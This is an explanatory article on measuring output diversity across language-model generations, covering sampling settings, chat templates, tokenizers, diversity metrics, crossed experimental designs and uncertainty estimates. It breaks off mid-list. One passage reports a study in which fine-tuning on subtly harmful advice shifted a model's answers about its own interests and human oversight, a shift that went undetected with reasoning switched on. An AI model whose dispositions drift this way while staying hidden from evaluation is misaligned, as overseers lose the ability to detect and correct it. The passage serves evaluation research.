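# Comparing output diversity across model generations when decoding settings, chat templates and tokenizers differ

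## What a diversity score measures and what can change it besides training

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A sampling procedure draws one piece at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats. Running the same prompt twenty times can therefore produce anything from one repeated answer to twenty different ones. Output diversity is how much the answers vary, and a diversity score expresses that variation as a number.

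Researchers compare diversity scores across generations of models. They may compare a base model, which has only been pretrained and continues text without a chat format, with the tuned model that a developer makes from it by further training to follow instructions. Or they may compare a tuned model with its successor, a later release in the same line. A lower score for the successor doesn't establish that training narrowed its outputs, because the developer may well have changed the chat template, the tokenizer and the default temperature in the same release, and any of those changes could have lowered the score by itself.

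Low diversity matters because methods that sample many answers and pick among them gain nothing from duplicates, and because uniform models risk homogenizing creative and value-laden text, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras warn in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The trend across generations also matters because newer models can train on text that older models wrote, and repeatedly training models this way reduced diversity in experiments that Guo, Shang and Clavel cite in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024).

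In such a comparison, a confound is any difference between the two runs, other than training, that changes the score. Its effect can be as large as the differences under study. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models. For 25 of the models, Parikh could switch off the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Their average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, a difference of 0.56 bits with no change to the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two Anthropic models of the same generation, differ by 0.57 bits on the same scale.

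### The path from weights to score

One of Parikh's prompts is "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Before a tuned model reads it, software wraps it in a chat template, the role markers and special tokens that show where the user's message begins and ends. The software may also add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user did not write. A base model has no template, so the tester gives it plain text to continue. The first confound is therefore that the two models read different inputs before any sampling starts. Two tuned models from different releases often read different inputs too.

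The tokenizer then splits the wrapped text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the model generates its answer in the same units. If one model's tokenizer has "sycamore" as a single token and another's splits it in two, the first model generates the word in one random draw and the second in two. Any metric that counts tokens also changes.

Next, the model uses its weights, the numbers learned in training, to compute one logit for each vocabulary entry from the token sequence. A logit is an unbounded score that is higher for more likely continuations. A comparison of training is about this step. Everything before and after it depends on someone's choice of input, sampling rule or metric.

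Sampling needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them. For logits $u_1, \ldots, u_{|V|}$ over a vocabulary $V$, with temperature $T$, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j/T)}.$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. For a toy vocabulary of three tree names with logits of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are as follows.

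| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 3 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| maple | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| pine | 1 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Two independent draws from the same logits agree about 77% of the time at temperature T = 0.5 and 39% of the time at T = 2. A tester who ran an old model at one of these settings and a new model at the other would therefore measure a large difference in diversity even if the models were identical.

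Truncation comes next in most setups: the software discards unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p,$$

where $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text so far. It then divides each surviving probability by the sum over the set and gives every other token a probability of zero. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

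These rules interact with temperature. In the example above, top-p at 0.9 removes "pine" at T = 1 because "oak" and "maple" together already reach 0.91. At T = 2 they reach only 0.81, so top-p keeps "pine". Min-p at 0.1 keeps "pine" at both temperatures. The choice of rule matters most at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about rainbows that ends with "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p raises the probability only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9%.

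Temperature and truncation settings are often defaults chosen by the developer or the company that hosts the model. A host may also ignore the value a tester requests, as Parikh found with temperature, so differences in these settings can confound a comparison without showing up in the test script.

The model keeps drawing tokens until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the tokens are then converted to text. Most testers clean the text before scoring it. Parikh's script lowercases each reply, strips punctuation and emoji and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." counts as "blue". Karouzos and colleagues delete the reasoning trace and score only the final answer. A cleaning rule that suits one generation's output may leave another's greetings or list markers in place, and the metric then counts them as part of the answer. The metric is the last stage where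 something besides training can change the score, because some metrics depend on length, the tokenizer or surface wording as well as the variety the tester meant to measure.

### Scores for one model's answers

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, define a diversity metric as a function that takes a set of responses to one prompt and returns a number. The average over many prompts is the model's overall score. This score measures within-model diversity, which is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Guo and colleagues apply similar formulas to one output per prompt and compare outputs across prompts, so their figures can't be compared directly with within-model figures.

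A set of answers can have high lexical diversity (variety of words) but low semantic diversity (variety of meaning). Tevet and Berant give the example of answering "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" or "Very little, it was uneventful". These answers share almost no words but mean the same thing.

The simplest lexical metric is distinct-n. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and

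$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The answers "I like oak", "I like pine" and "I like oak" contain nine words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 4/9, or 0.44. They contain six two-word runs, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.5. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which introduced the metric, divides by the number of words even for two-word runs, which would give 0.33. Published distinct-2 values can therefore differ just because they were calculated with different denominators.

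The division was there to stop long outputs from scoring high, and it overcorrects. Each further word always adds to the denominator but adds to the numerator only if it is new. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, sampled texts of increasing length from one fixed word distribution and saw the score drop sharply, although the distribution had not changed. Their replacement, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different tokens $N$ by the number one would expect if all $C$ tokens came at random, with equal chances, from a vocabulary of size $V$:

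$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

For the nine words above and a toy vocabulary of ten, the expected number is 6.13 and EAD is 0.65. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number is almost nine and EAD drops back to 0.44, so the correction changes the score noticeably only on large sets of text. The score also depends on $V$, which Karouzos and colleagues take from each model's own tokenizer.

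Limited evidence suggests that EAD is better than plain distinct. Liu and colleagues ranked ten dialogue systems with each metric and compared the rankings with human ratings of diversity. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 with plain distinct to 0.62 with EAD on one dataset of everyday conversations, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. They also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter text.

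For meaning, testers use an embedding model, a separate network that maps each answer to a vector so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. Mean pairwise embedding distance for $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$ is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Suppose that "I like pine" has a cosine similarity of 0.4 (an invented figure) with each copy of "I like oak", and that the two copies have a similarity of 1 with each other. The average over the three pairs is 0.6, so $D$ is 0.4. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1, so they would report 0.2.

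The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, arrange the similarities of $n$ answers in an $n \times n$ matrix $S$ and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of $S/n$. These are never negative and sum to 1, so they behave like shares of a population, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

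The result is an effective number of different items. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) restates its range as 1, when all samples are identical, to $n$, when they are all fully dissimilar. The three tree answers have eigenvalues of about 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which give a score of 1.75. If "pine" had no similarity to "oak", the score would be 1.89 rather than 2, because one of the two distinct answers is twice as common as the other. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the two semantic metrics share an embedding model, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

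Lexical and semantic diversity scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories written by the base model and the final reasoning version of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Between the two versions, EAD, a lexical score, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance, a semantic score, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

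Lexical and semantic diversity scores may also react differently to sampling. Tevet and Berant concluded that decoding settings such as temperature mostly change the form of text rather than its content. Their evidence was indirect, because they inferred this from word-based metrics, which tracked the settings closely but were poor at identifying sets of answers that human writers had made different in meaning. Their study used text generated by GPT-2-era models. If the finding holds for current models, a mismatch in temperature distorts a lexical comparison more than a semantic one.

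One-word answers need no embeddings, since exact matching is enough. Say that eight runs give "oak" six times and "maple" and "pine" once each. Answer entropy uses the share $p(a)$ of each different answer $a$:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\log_2 p(a),$$

here 1.06 bits. Self-distinctness is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples:

$$\text{self-distinctness} = \frac{\text{number of different answers}}{\text{number of samples}},$$

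here 3/8, or 0.375. Four oaks, two maples and two pines would leave self-distinctness where it is and raise the entropy to 1.5 bits, so entropy registers a change in balance that self-distinctness misses.

Output length and sample size also affect these scores, so a comparison has to hold both fixed. With eight samples, entropy cannot exceed 3 bits and the Vendi Score cannot exceed 8. Guo and colleagues compute their lexical score on 40,000 randomly chosen n-grams to limit the influence of length.

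### Scores against other models

Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ. The metrics above do not measure it when applied to one model at a time. For example, a model that answers "pine" eight times out of eight has an entropy of zero, but if nearly every other model answers "oak", it still adds variety to what people who use several models will read.

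Parikh's answer-choice surprisal does. For each category $c$, pool the answers of all the other models into a field $F$. An answer $a$ then has the surprisal

$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{\text{count}_F(a) + 1}{|F| + V_c},$$

where $V_c$ is the number of different answers that the field and the model under test gave between them. The added 1 keeps an answer that nobody else gave from having infinite surprisal. A model's score is the mean of $s(a)$ over all its answers, and each extra bit means that those answers are, on average, half as likely under the field.

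Suppose the field's answers are 92 "oak", 6 "maple" and 2 "pine". "Oak" then scores 0.15 bits, "maple" 3.88 and "pine" 5.10. The model that answers "oak" six times, "maple" once and "pine" once averages 1.23 bits. The model that always answers "pine" averages 5.10, even though its self-distinctness is only 0.125. These values depend on which models are in the panel, though Parikh's ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993) when each model's relatives were excluded.

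High surprisal can come from steady but unusual answers or from widely scattered ones. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs. Its average self-distinctness is 0.20, and its surprisal of 1.76 bits comes from steady answers that other models seldom give. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 3.23 bits against 1.61 for its predecessor v3-0324, which was built on the same base model. This looks like a large move away from other models' answers, but the newer model's answers also varied far more. It gave eight identical answers in only 7 of the 96 categories, compared with 35 for the older model. Wide sampling raises surprisal by itself because it reaches rarer answers more often, and self-distinctness and surprisal correlate at 0.85 across Parikh's whole panel. When Parikh reran both DeepSeek models at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates random sampling, they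 scored 2.03 and 1.48, and the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55.

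## Deciding what to hold fixed and laying out the runs

Both gaps between the DeepSeek models are valid, and a tester should choose whether to report the one with ordinary sampling or the one at temperature 0 based on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model for customers needs to know how varied its answers are with the settings those customers will get. Someone studying training needs to know how the new weights change the output when the prompt and settings stay the same. A developer who can pick any settings needs to know how the models compare over the whole range.

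### As served, at matched settings, or over a range

An as-served comparison runs each model with the system prompt, chat template, reasoning mode and decoding settings that its users get. This is useful because it measures the kind of text that people read and publish, and that later models may train on. If a developer lowers the default temperature in a new release and the answers become more alike, users get less variety, even if the model could produce more at another setting.

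The drawback is that nobody can trace an as-served gap to its cause. Of the 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers at the default setting than with reasoning off. A successor that reasons by default could therefore score lower than its predecessor even if the two would score the same without reasoning. Hosting also affects the score. The final checkpoint of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally at 8-bit precision and 1.90 bits through a commercial host, and the two runs had the same most common answer in only 58 of the 96 categories. Comparing a local run of one model with a hosted run of another is therefore unfair.

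A matched-setting comparison gives every model the same nominal prompts and settings. This rules out the differences that matching removes, so any remaining gap in diversity is better evidence about the weights. Karouzos and colleagues used this design for 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, drawing 16 answers per prompt from each at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7.

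The remaining option is to run each model at several settings and compare the curves. This is the most informative design for anyone who controls the settings, and it protects against generalizing from one arbitrary choice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of model-written and human texts, and found that GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 but ranked second to last at temperature 0. However, this design takes many more runs, and if the curves cross, there is no overall ranking.

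How much the settings matter also depends on the score. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) measured how much of the variation in several scores came from the training checkpoint and how much from the decoding settings, for models that generate graphs. Decoding settings accounted for 73–99% of the variation in novelty on three datasets. On most datasets, the checkpoint accounted for more than 76% of the variation in how much of the expected material the models left out.

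### Why equal settings are not neutral

In the earlier example, the tree names had logits of 3, 2 and 1. A hypothetical successor model gives them logits of 4.5, 3 and 1.5. At temperature 1, two draws agree 51% of the time for the old model and 65% for the successor. If the successor's developer sets its default temperature to 1.5, dividing by 1.5 turns its logits back into 3, 2 and 1, so users get the same distribution as before. A matched-setting comparison at temperature 1 then shows a loss of diversity, while an as-served comparison shows none. A range comparison shows that the two models can produce the same distributions, each at its own temperature.

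Real models differ in more than the scale of their logits, so a common setting may suit one model and hurt another. Karouzos and colleagues measured how their common setting affected the base model's diversity. On average, embedding distance was 11% lower and EAD 18% lower than under the model's recommended settings. They call these reductions modest next to the 62% fall in embedding distance between the base model and the first reasoning checkpoint, which is a fair description of the reduction in embedding distance.

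The lexical result is less secure. Averaged over the 15 tasks, EAD rises from 0.43 for the base model to 0.58 for the final reasoning version at the common setting. The base model scores 0.51 at its recommended settings, which would remove more than half of that rise. The effect of the common setting on the base model also varied by task. On one set of news summaries, the base model's embedding distance was 10% higher at the common setting than at its recommended settings, possibly because the common setting lowers the temperature but discards fewer tokens.

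Studies of accuracy show the same problem with other models. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tested models on inferring rules from examples, using four prompts and six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3. No prompt was best for every model. Ministral-8B degraded above a temperature of 1.1, and its accuracy varied by 0.18 across the combinations of prompt and temperature, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for most of the others. With about 100 problems per combination, differences of a few hundredths are noise, but 0.18 is well above that. Running every model at 1.2 would have particularly disadvantaged Ministral-8B. In a diversity comparison, the same degradation might make the model look better, because broken answers tend to differ from one another.

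The choice of a shared prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave five pretrained models the same science questions in two widely used prompt styles. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with the first style and 25.9% with the second, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% and 72.4%. Mistral-7B led by 9.9 points with the first style and 46.5 with the second, although both models received the same prompt each time.

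### Crossing models with conditions

If no common setting is neutral, it is safer to use more than one. A crossed design runs every model under every condition it can accept. Two models and two chat templates give four combinations, or cells. The following scores are invented.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| New model | 0.34 | 0.22 |

A tester who ran each model only with its own template would see the score fall from 0.40 to 0.22, a raw drop of 0.18. The other two cells let the tester divide the drop between the model and the template, but the division depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first lowers the score by 0.06 (from 0.40 to 0.34), and changing the template then lowers it by another 0.12. In the opposite order, the template accounts for 0.10 and the model for 0.08.

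The two orders disagree because the template has a larger effect on the new model than on the old one. This is an interaction. With $y$ for the score, the model as the first subscript and the template as the second, its size is

$$I = y_{\text{new,new}} - y_{\text{new,old}} - y_{\text{old,new}} + y_{\text{old,old}} = 0.22 - 0.34 - 0.30 + 0.40 = -0.02.$$

The two changes lower the score by 0.06 and 0.10 when each is made alone to the original setup, but by 0.18 when they are made together. A tester who returned to the original setup before each change would be unable to account for the extra 0.02.

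Neither order has a better claim than the other when a developer made both changes in one release. The usual solution is to average over the orders:

$$\text{model} = \frac{0.06 + 0.08}{2} = 0.07, \qquad \text{template} = \frac{0.12 + 0.10}{2} = 0.11.$$

These add up to the raw drop of 0.18. The rule, known in game theory as the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally between the two changes. The equal split is a convention, so a report should give all four cells and the interaction alongside the averages. If the interaction is as large as the averages, there is no single "effect of the model" to report.

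A fixed order can be reasonable if the researcher states a reason for it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable reasoning results are, attributes variation to the benchmark, the system and the difficulty of each item before it considers the number of tokens used. This order is meant to avoid mistaking differences in the mix of tasks for effects of token use.

Interactions can hide the effect of training completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered questions about its own interests and human oversight much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured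 alignment, not diversity, but a tester who had run only the reasoning condition would have concluded that most of this training did nothing.

Karouzos and colleagues ran each of their three reasoning checkpoints with reasoning on and off. They conclude that switching it off does not recover the diversity lost in training, and their results support this on most tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, switching reasoning off raised the final checkpoint's embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model preferred 12.5% of them to the reference summary, down from 38.2%, so some of the recovered diversity may come from mistakes.

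Crossing conditions multiplies the number of runs. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) crossed two prompts, two reasoning modes and four temperatures on 39 mathematics problems, which took 624 runs with one answer each. One answer is enough to measure accuracy, but measuring within-model diversity takes several. With 16 answers for each combination of problem and settings, the same plan would take 9,984 runs. Each further condition with two options doubles the total, so it makes sense to cross the conditions that changed between the releases and hold the rest at one stated value.

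### Pairing prompts and estimating uncertainty

Every cell should use the same prompts. Some prompts draw varied answers from nearly all models and others draw almost none. In Parikh's census, 99% of the answers for a desert were "Sahara", while the most common reptile took only 27%. If a tester averages each model separately and then subtracts, these differences between prompts add noise to the result. Subtracting prompt by prompt removes much of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference between models $A$ and $B$ over $n$ prompts as

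$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_{A-B}) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without extra runs. Pairing can therefore detect a difference even when the models' separate error bars overlap. In the census, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.94 bits (90% interval 1.70 to 2.20) and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.60 (1.41 to 1.79). When Parikh shuffled the two models' labels within each category 10,000 times, fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced a difference as large as the observed one.

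To put an interval around a difference, a tester can resample the prompts, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. For each prompt, compute the difference between the two models' scores.
2. Draw as many prompts as there are in the set, at random and with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times (Parikh used 2,000 draws) and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages as a 90% interval.

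In a crossed design, each draw of a prompt should include all of its cells, so that the intervals for the model effect, the template effect and their interaction come from the same draws. Resampling individual answers within a prompt is a mistake for diversity scores, because drawing with replacement creates duplicates. With 16 answers, a resampled pair has a 1 in 16 chance of being the same answer twice, which makes mean pairwise distance about 6% too low.

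Paraphrases of a prompt are not independent prompts. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and resampled whole questions rather than individual versions. Miller shows the effect of grouping on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when he treated every translation as a separate question and 1.62 when he grouped translations of the same question.

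More answers per prompt also help, up to a point, as long as both models get the same number. For a score that averages over answers, such as surprisal, the variance of a model's overall score with $K$ answers per prompt is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variation between prompts and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variation between answers to prompt $i$. Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both. In a paired comparison much of the first term cancels, so extra answers are worth more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, at about 4 percentage points with single answers and 1 to 2 points after averaging many. Lowering the temperature would cut the noise too, but Miller advises against it even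 for accuracy because it changes the behavior under test, and in a diversity comparison it would remove the very thing the tester wants to measure.

It is worth comparing a model with itself before comparing it with another. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical software library, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan includes this check in the method as a null test, in which two independent samples from the same model should show a difference of about zero. The spread of these differences shows the smallest real change the setup could detect.

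*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with more items, prompt variants and repetitions from the effects of temperature, model and scoring method, which do not. Running a thousand prompts at temperature 0.7, for example, gives a precise estimate for that temperature but doesn't show how the result would change at another. The paper recommends running several designs and either averaging the results or reporting how much they vary.

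### When a cell cannot be run

It is better to compare a base model and a tuned model under a condition both accept, usually plain text. The base model may never have learned what the tuned model's role markers mean, so pasting them into its prompt would reveal little about its diversity. That leaves three cells: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with plain text, and the tuned model with its template. Comparing the two plain-text cells shows the effect of the weights under an input that is unusual for the tuned model, and comparing the tuned model's two cells shows the effect of its template. The interaction between weights and template stays unknown. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of story writing by small models, likewise examines conversation templates and fine-tuning steps separately.

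Unless the models are compared under a common condition, the measured gap combines the effects of training and format. Parikh ran base models on plain text and tuned models with a chat template, and the output diversity of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning. Parikh notes that part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

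A second measurement, which needs no generated answers, helped separate the two. Parikh measured the probability each model gave to about six of the panel's most popular answers in each category. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model ranked the panel's favorite first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning raised the favorite's share of the probability among those candidates from 0.44 to 0.58. So the preference existed before fine-tuning, although the prompts in this check were still framed differently for the two models.

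When a model has been retired, its missing runs can't be collected later. Parikh planned to collect 80,640 answers but got 78,708. The shortfall was mostly because some models left the host's catalog before the prompt set grew from 31 categories to 96. Three models have answers for only the original 31. Comparing their averages with other models' averages over 96 categories would mix differences between models with differences between prompts, so Parikh rescored every model on the 31 shared categories. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the full one, and each of the three models moved by at most one rank.

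A number copied from the old model's technical report is a poor substitute for a run under comparable conditions. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, gave the same models very different scores and even ranked them differently. Saved answers are much more useful than saved scores because a tester can clean and score old text with new code, although they cannot change the prompt or temperature that produced it.

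When a cell is missing, a tester can sometimes put bounds on the model's effect, which is more honest than guessing the missing score. Suppose that in the invented example the new model would not accept the old template. With the three remaining cells, the tester can only change the template first and then the model, which gives the model an effect of 0.08. The average over both orders would be $0.08 + I/2$, where $I$ is the interaction. If, judging from similar pairs of models, $I$ lies between −0.04 and 0.04, the model's share of the drop lies between 0.06 and 0.10.

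### Keeping a series comparable over time

A tester who wants to follow a model line over several years has to fix the prompts in advance and keep them word for word, because small changes in wording can change the answers. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for "a gemstone" and 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone". New prompts can be added as a separate set, as in the census, so that the old set still gives an unbroken series.

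The metric code and any embedding model should also stay fixed. Kaplan argues that a scorer's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same both times, unless the scorer can't detect the change at all. The errors do cancel if an embedding model rates every distance 0.05 too high. But an embedding model that halves every distance also halves the measured difference between models, and one that handles newer models' style worse than older models' will produce a trend even if diversity hasn't changed. If a better embedding model becomes available, the tester should rescore all the saved answers with it and keep the old scores for comparison. Parikh also freezes each version of the answer pool used to compute surprisal scores, since adding new models changes the reference for every model.

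The mix of small and flagship models also needs to stay the same across generations. Across 58 models from six major providers, newer models tended to have lower surprisal (a rank correlation of −0.27 between surprisal and release order). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

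Sooner or later some condition has to change, perhaps because a host drops a setting. The tester then needs an overlap run, which reruns an older model under the new conditions to connect the results from before and after the change. In the invented example, the old model scores 0.40 with the old template and 0.30 with the new one, so the new template lowers its score by 0.10. Adding 0.10 to the new model's 0.22 gives an estimate of 0.32 for the old template, but the true value is 0.34. The estimate is off by 0.02 because of the interaction between model and template, which makes the new model's score fall by 0.12 instead of 0.10. Overlap runs on several older models show whether the drop is roughly constant, in which case one correction will do for all.

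A series of results can shift even when the tester changes nothing, because a company may update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

Parikh checked the census for this kind of drift. Of the 44 models tested in July 2026, 41 were still available in September and October, and Parikh compared their pooled answers from the two periods on the original 31 prompts. The measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer shares $P$ and $Q$ and the entropy $H$ defined earlier, it is

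$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of answers ranges from 0 bits, when each answer has the same share in both sets, to 1 bit, when the sets have no answer in common. If one answer's share fell from 90% to 75% and the same second answer made up the rest in both sets, the divergence would be about 0.029 bits.

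Over the three months, the average divergence was 0.031 bits per category. Two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028 bits, so the answers changed hardly more than they would from random sampling alone. The most common answer changed in two of the 31 categories, from "sapphire" to "diamond" for a gemstone and from "ant" to "butterfly" for an insect. This check supports pooling the July and autumn answers as a common reference. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because changes in opposite directions can cancel when models are pooled. A tester tracking one model needs to repeat the comparison on that model's own answers.

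## Matching chat templates, system prompts and answer formats

Two models can receive different text even when a tester gives them identical prompts. A chat template adds its own text around every prompt, and a developer can change that text in any release. A tester who uses the same script for years may therefore be giving newer models different input.

### What each model reads

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the full text that five tuned models received for the request "Please write a news about a random topic." A base model would receive only the request.

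| Model | Text around the request |
|---|---|
| Base model | None |
| Tulu 3 | A user marker before it and an assistant marker after it |
| Phi 3.5 | The same two markers, plus an end marker after the request |
| Mistral 7B | A start-of-text token and a pair of instruction markers |
| Llama 3 | A start-of-text token, a header naming the user, an end-of-turn token and a header naming the assistant |
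| Qwen2.5 | A system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."), then user and assistant markers |

The marker at the end of the prompt signals to a tuned model that an answer comes next. A base model has no such cue. It might write a news story, a second request or a forum reply, since any of these can follow a request in ordinary text. Some of the variety in its output therefore comes from producing different kinds of text, which has little to do with how many different news stories it could write.

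Qwen's chat template adds a default system prompt that the tester never typed. A template can also insert the current date, so the same script sends a different prompt each day. Switches that turn reasoning on or off may also work by adding text. Karouzos and colleagues turned reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block.

To solve this, testers can print the finished prompt before sending it and save it with the answers. Comparing the saved prompts for the old and new models shows every insertion, including mistakes such as a duplicate start-of-text token. With hosted models, testers usually can't see the finished prompt, so they can save only the request they sent.

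### Full template against bare request

Yun and colleagues ran each of the five tuned models with its full template and again with the bare request, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The weights were the same, so any systematic difference in diversity comes from the template. For six of the nine tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured mean pairwise embedding distance. In one of these tasks the model writes a sentence that uses certain words, in two it answers questions, and in three it continues a story. The other three tasks were open-ended requests for news, travel recommendations and book recommendations. GPT-4o labeled each of these answers with a topic, place or title, and the score was the entropy of the labels.

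The bare request gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On ROCStory, a set of short everyday stories, Llama-3-8B scored 0.19 with its template and 0.38 without it. The averages over the six embedding tasks are as follows.

| Model | Full template | Bare request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 37% |
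| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.31 | 71% |

Models gain different amounts of diversity when the template is removed, so a tester can't ignore the template when comparing them. Mistral and Phi score the same with their templates but differ by 0.06 without them, while Llama leads Qwen by 0.04 with templates and by almost nothing without them. The template doesn't explain every difference between models, though, because Tulu is more diverse with its template than any of the others are with a bare request.

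The four exceptions are small. Llama scored 0.29 with its template and 0.27 without it when it had to build a sentence from given words. The other three are Qwen's news and book recommendations and Tulu's travel recommendations, all of them open-ended tasks, whose scores are harder to interpret. Yun and colleagues define the open-ended score as normalized entropy,

$$D_{\text{topic}} = \frac{-\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)}{\log |\mathcal{E}|},$$

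where $P(e)$ is the share of answers with label $e$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of different labels. This cannot exceed 1, yet their travel and book scores run from 1.0 to 4.8. Those are probably plain entropies without the division. The news scores are all below 0.22 in this experiment and above 1.5 in a later one, so the open-ended figures are not comparable across tasks or experiments. The embedding results do not have this problem.

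Embedding distance can respond to form as well as content. In the news task, bare requests also produced answers that varied more in length and number of sentences. When Parikh piloted the census with free-form answers and an embedding metric, ERNIE 4.5 looked like the most unusual model in the panel, but mainly because of its wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, it landed in the more conventional half. Differences in form could explain some of the gap between the full template and the bare request, but probably not all of it, since the topics of the news items changed as well. When Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 headlines under each condition, the templated ones were overwhelmingly about science, while the others also covered sports, health and politics.

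### Which part of the template matters

To find out what causes the effect, Yun and colleagues took the template apart in four steps:

1. The full template, with its special tokens.
2. A fake template with the same layout, in which meaningless strings replace the special tokens.
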